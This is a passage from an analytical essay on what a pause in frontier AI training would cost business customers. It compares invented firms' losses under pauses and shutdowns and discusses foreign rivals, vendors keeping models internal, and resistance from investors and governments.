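A supporter of a long pause could reply that businesses have barely begun to use what present models can do. There is some evidence for this. On Demirer and colleagues' scale, the median score on OpenRouter rose by 0.14 in 2025, to 0.44, while the best model scored above 0.7. At the same pace, the median would have taken nearly two more years to reach 0.7, even if nobody had trained another model:

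(0.70 − 0.44) / 0.14 ≈ 1.9 years

Individual companies could also get more out of existing models. Verint found a cheaper and more accurate model only because its old one was about to be retired. Software companies have far more AI-written code than their staff can review and release, and a model that writes code faster won't help them much until they reorganize how they do both.

But much of the unused capability in AI models is expensive. On Cursor's programming test, Claude Fable 5.2 costs about 34 times as much per task as Claude Haiku 5.5. A business that uses Haiku because of its price can't simply move up to Fable when releases stop. New models have been making each level of capability cheaper, and a pause would slow that. The two-year figure is probably too optimistic for customers who won't pay more.

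It is also an average, and a company that already uses the best model for everything has no unused capability to move up to, though it may still find better ways to use that model. A model that could review code reliably would also relieve the shortage of human reviewers.

### Companies that planned on better models

Some firms have already spent money on products that no current model can run. Suppose the ten engineers in the earlier example, whose assistant needs a more reliable model, each cost $15,000 a month. A six-month pause would cost their firm $900,000, or less if the engineers could do other useful work while they waited. If the pause lasted five years, the firm would cancel the project and lose most of what it had spent.

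A pause with a known length would do less damage than an open-ended one, because firms could plan around it. With no end date, the firm with ten engineers wouldn't know whether to keep the team together. Some firms would even benefit from the certainty. A business that has put off automating its invoices because it expects a much better model next spring would have no reason to keep waiting.

Counting businesses can also obscure which customers would lose the most. If nine support desks each spend $1,000 a month on AI and one coding company spends $100,000, then 90% of the firms may be content with old models while the one that isn't accounts for 92% of the spending. Real spending may be similarly lopsided, since programming accounted for more than half of OpenRouter's tokens by late 2025 and programmers use models closer to the frontier than most customers do. This weakens the claim that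 a pause would do customers little harm. It barely affects the comparison with a shutdown, which would deprive the coding company of its whole product.

### Rivals outside the pause

The Future of Life Institute argued in 2023 that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. Two years later, the treaty's drafters were less confident, estimating that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone. They thought the next developer might take a couple of years to catch up if the United States and China both paused but didn't enforce the pause elsewhere.

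Customers might not suffer much if one country paused alone, since many of them could switch to foreign models. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, so a business could run them without sending its data abroad. The paused vendors would suffer more. So would a bank or defense supplier that can't use Chinese models, because its foreign competitors would get better ones.

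The same thing can happen between two customers. Suppose a coding-tool company depends on vendors that have paused training, while a rival gets better models elsewhere. If the rival takes 5% of the company's remaining subscribers each month, the company will have 54% of its original subscribers after a year and less than 5% after five years, so the pause would affect it much as a shutdown would, but more slowly.

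### A support desk and a coding-tool company

The customer-service firm from the earlier example earns $400,000 a month from its model. It upgrades after every fourth release, or every 16 months, and each upgrade adds $10,000 a month. If a pause started when the firm was one release behind, its next three upgrades would have come 12, 28 and 44 months into the pause.

With a six-month pause, each of those upgrades comes six months late, and the firm loses $180,000 over five years. With a five-year pause, the firm never gets them, which costs it $960,000 but saves it $180,000 in migrations. It also gains $90,000 by moving to the last version available, because it now has time to recover the expense of the move. The net loss is $690,000.

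Suppose a coding-tool company takes in the same $400,000 a month, all from subscriptions. Each year of better models would bring in enough new subscribers to add $100,000 a month, and without better models its revenue would stay flat. These figures are invented, and they count the coding company's revenue, not its profit. The table measures every loss against five years in which better models keep arriving.

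| Loss over five years | Customer-service firm | Coding-tool company |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause | $0.2 million | $2.9 million |
| Five-year pause | $0.7 million | $15 million |
| All AI models switched off for five years | Up to $24.8 million | $39 million |

Even a five-year pause costs the customer-service firm only about 3% as much as a switch-off would, but it costs the coding company about 38% as much. Both would prefer the pause, but only the customer-service firm could fairly call a long one cheap.

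Most of the coding company's $2.9 million loss from a six-month pause comes after the pause ends, because every later model in the table is also assumed to arrive six months late. If developers caught up within six months of restarting, the loss would be about $0.3 million. They might manage this if they kept doing research and building data centers during the pause. The draft treaty would make catching up harder, because it also restricts research.

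The customer-service figures depend on small, steady improvements. A pause that prevented one large jump in quality would cost the firm much more.

### If vendors keep their best models to themselves

Customers can also stop getting better models while training continues. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that people inside and outside Anthropic and OpenAI are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Some think the companies could do this and still offer outsiders products for fields such as business, science and mathematics.

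An ordinary slow year could look much like a pause on training. A training run might produce a disappointing model, or safety checks might delay a release. OpenAI told Mills that it has adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

| What a customer would see | Training-only pause | Internal-only models | Slow year |
|---|---|---|---|
| More capable models on sale | None, once finished ones are out | None from that vendor | Few |
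| New small, cheap models | Depends on the rules | Possible, with internal models as teachers | Yes |
| Better products from the vendor itself | Only through better software | Yes, if internal models run them | Some |
| Who decides when upgrades resume | Governments, or developers acting together | The vendor | Nobody in particular |

The dental practice with the pinned phone line would see no difference between the three for a year or more. In all three cases, even a firm looking for an upgrade would find nothing much better on the list of models.

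If customers can't tell these cases apart, they depend on the release of better models, whether or not anyone is training them. Their tolerance of old versions is then equally good evidence for a halt to public releases, so it can't show that stopping training is the better policy. The reason for stopping training has to be safety. As Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Some laws would not address that problem. According to congress.wiki, S. 2938 defines deployment as giving access outside the developer's custody, so a developer could use a model itself without deploying it.

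The comparison also changes how much customers would lose from a pause, because they benefit from progress only if vendors release the results. If vendors would have kept their next three models internal anyway, customers would lose much less from a pause on training them. The objection that customers need better models therefore depends on how many of those models vendors would have released.

If vendors kept some models for internal use only, the coding-tool company's vendor could run its own coding product on a model that the company can't buy. The company would then be competing against its supplier with a worse model. A pause covering every vendor would stop the supplier from training such a model, so the company might reasonably prefer the pause.

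If Anthropic or OpenAI held back a much better model for a year, researchers could count the customers who canceled subscriptions, canceled projects or moved to other vendors. Those counts would measure dependence on upgrades far better than pinning does.

### Where resistance would come from

Investors may be a bigger obstacle to a pause than customers. In July 2026, Axios reported that roughly 40% of the stock market was tied to expectations about AI, and that a record one-third of American wealth was in those stocks. Share prices reflect the profits investors expect from future models, so they could fall on the day a government announced a pause, even though every existing model would still work. The treaty's drafters accept that their plan would impose costs on industry and financial markets. Share prices would presumably fall further in a shutdown, but investors could still fight a pause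 that most customers would barely notice.

The developers' position is mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic have both endorsed "Pacing the Frontier", which asks the US government to back international work on tools for controlling the pace of AI development. The statement doesn't call for a stop or pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Its signatories say competition prevents any company from slowing down alone. Some employees told Mills they fear executives will put profits ahead of safety.

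Government is another obstacle to a pause. Cappelletti wrote in September that President Trump had resisted calls for more oversight, including from the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Senate negotiators were meanwhile working on a narrower draft that would let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Proof that support desks can keep working with old models would probably not change many minds in the White House or the Senate.

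Pinning may be more useful to an AI company that is considering a pause of its own. Nolan says Anthropic and OpenAI are trying to look careful without slowing down so much that customers leave for a more capable competitor. Kim's data suggest that many customers would be slow to leave, since only 8% of the code changes that named a replacement model switched to another vendor, even though the old model was being withdrawn. But those customers could usually move to a newer model from the same vendor. If one vendor paused, any newer model would come from a competitor, and the coding companies that spend the most would have the strongest reason to switch.
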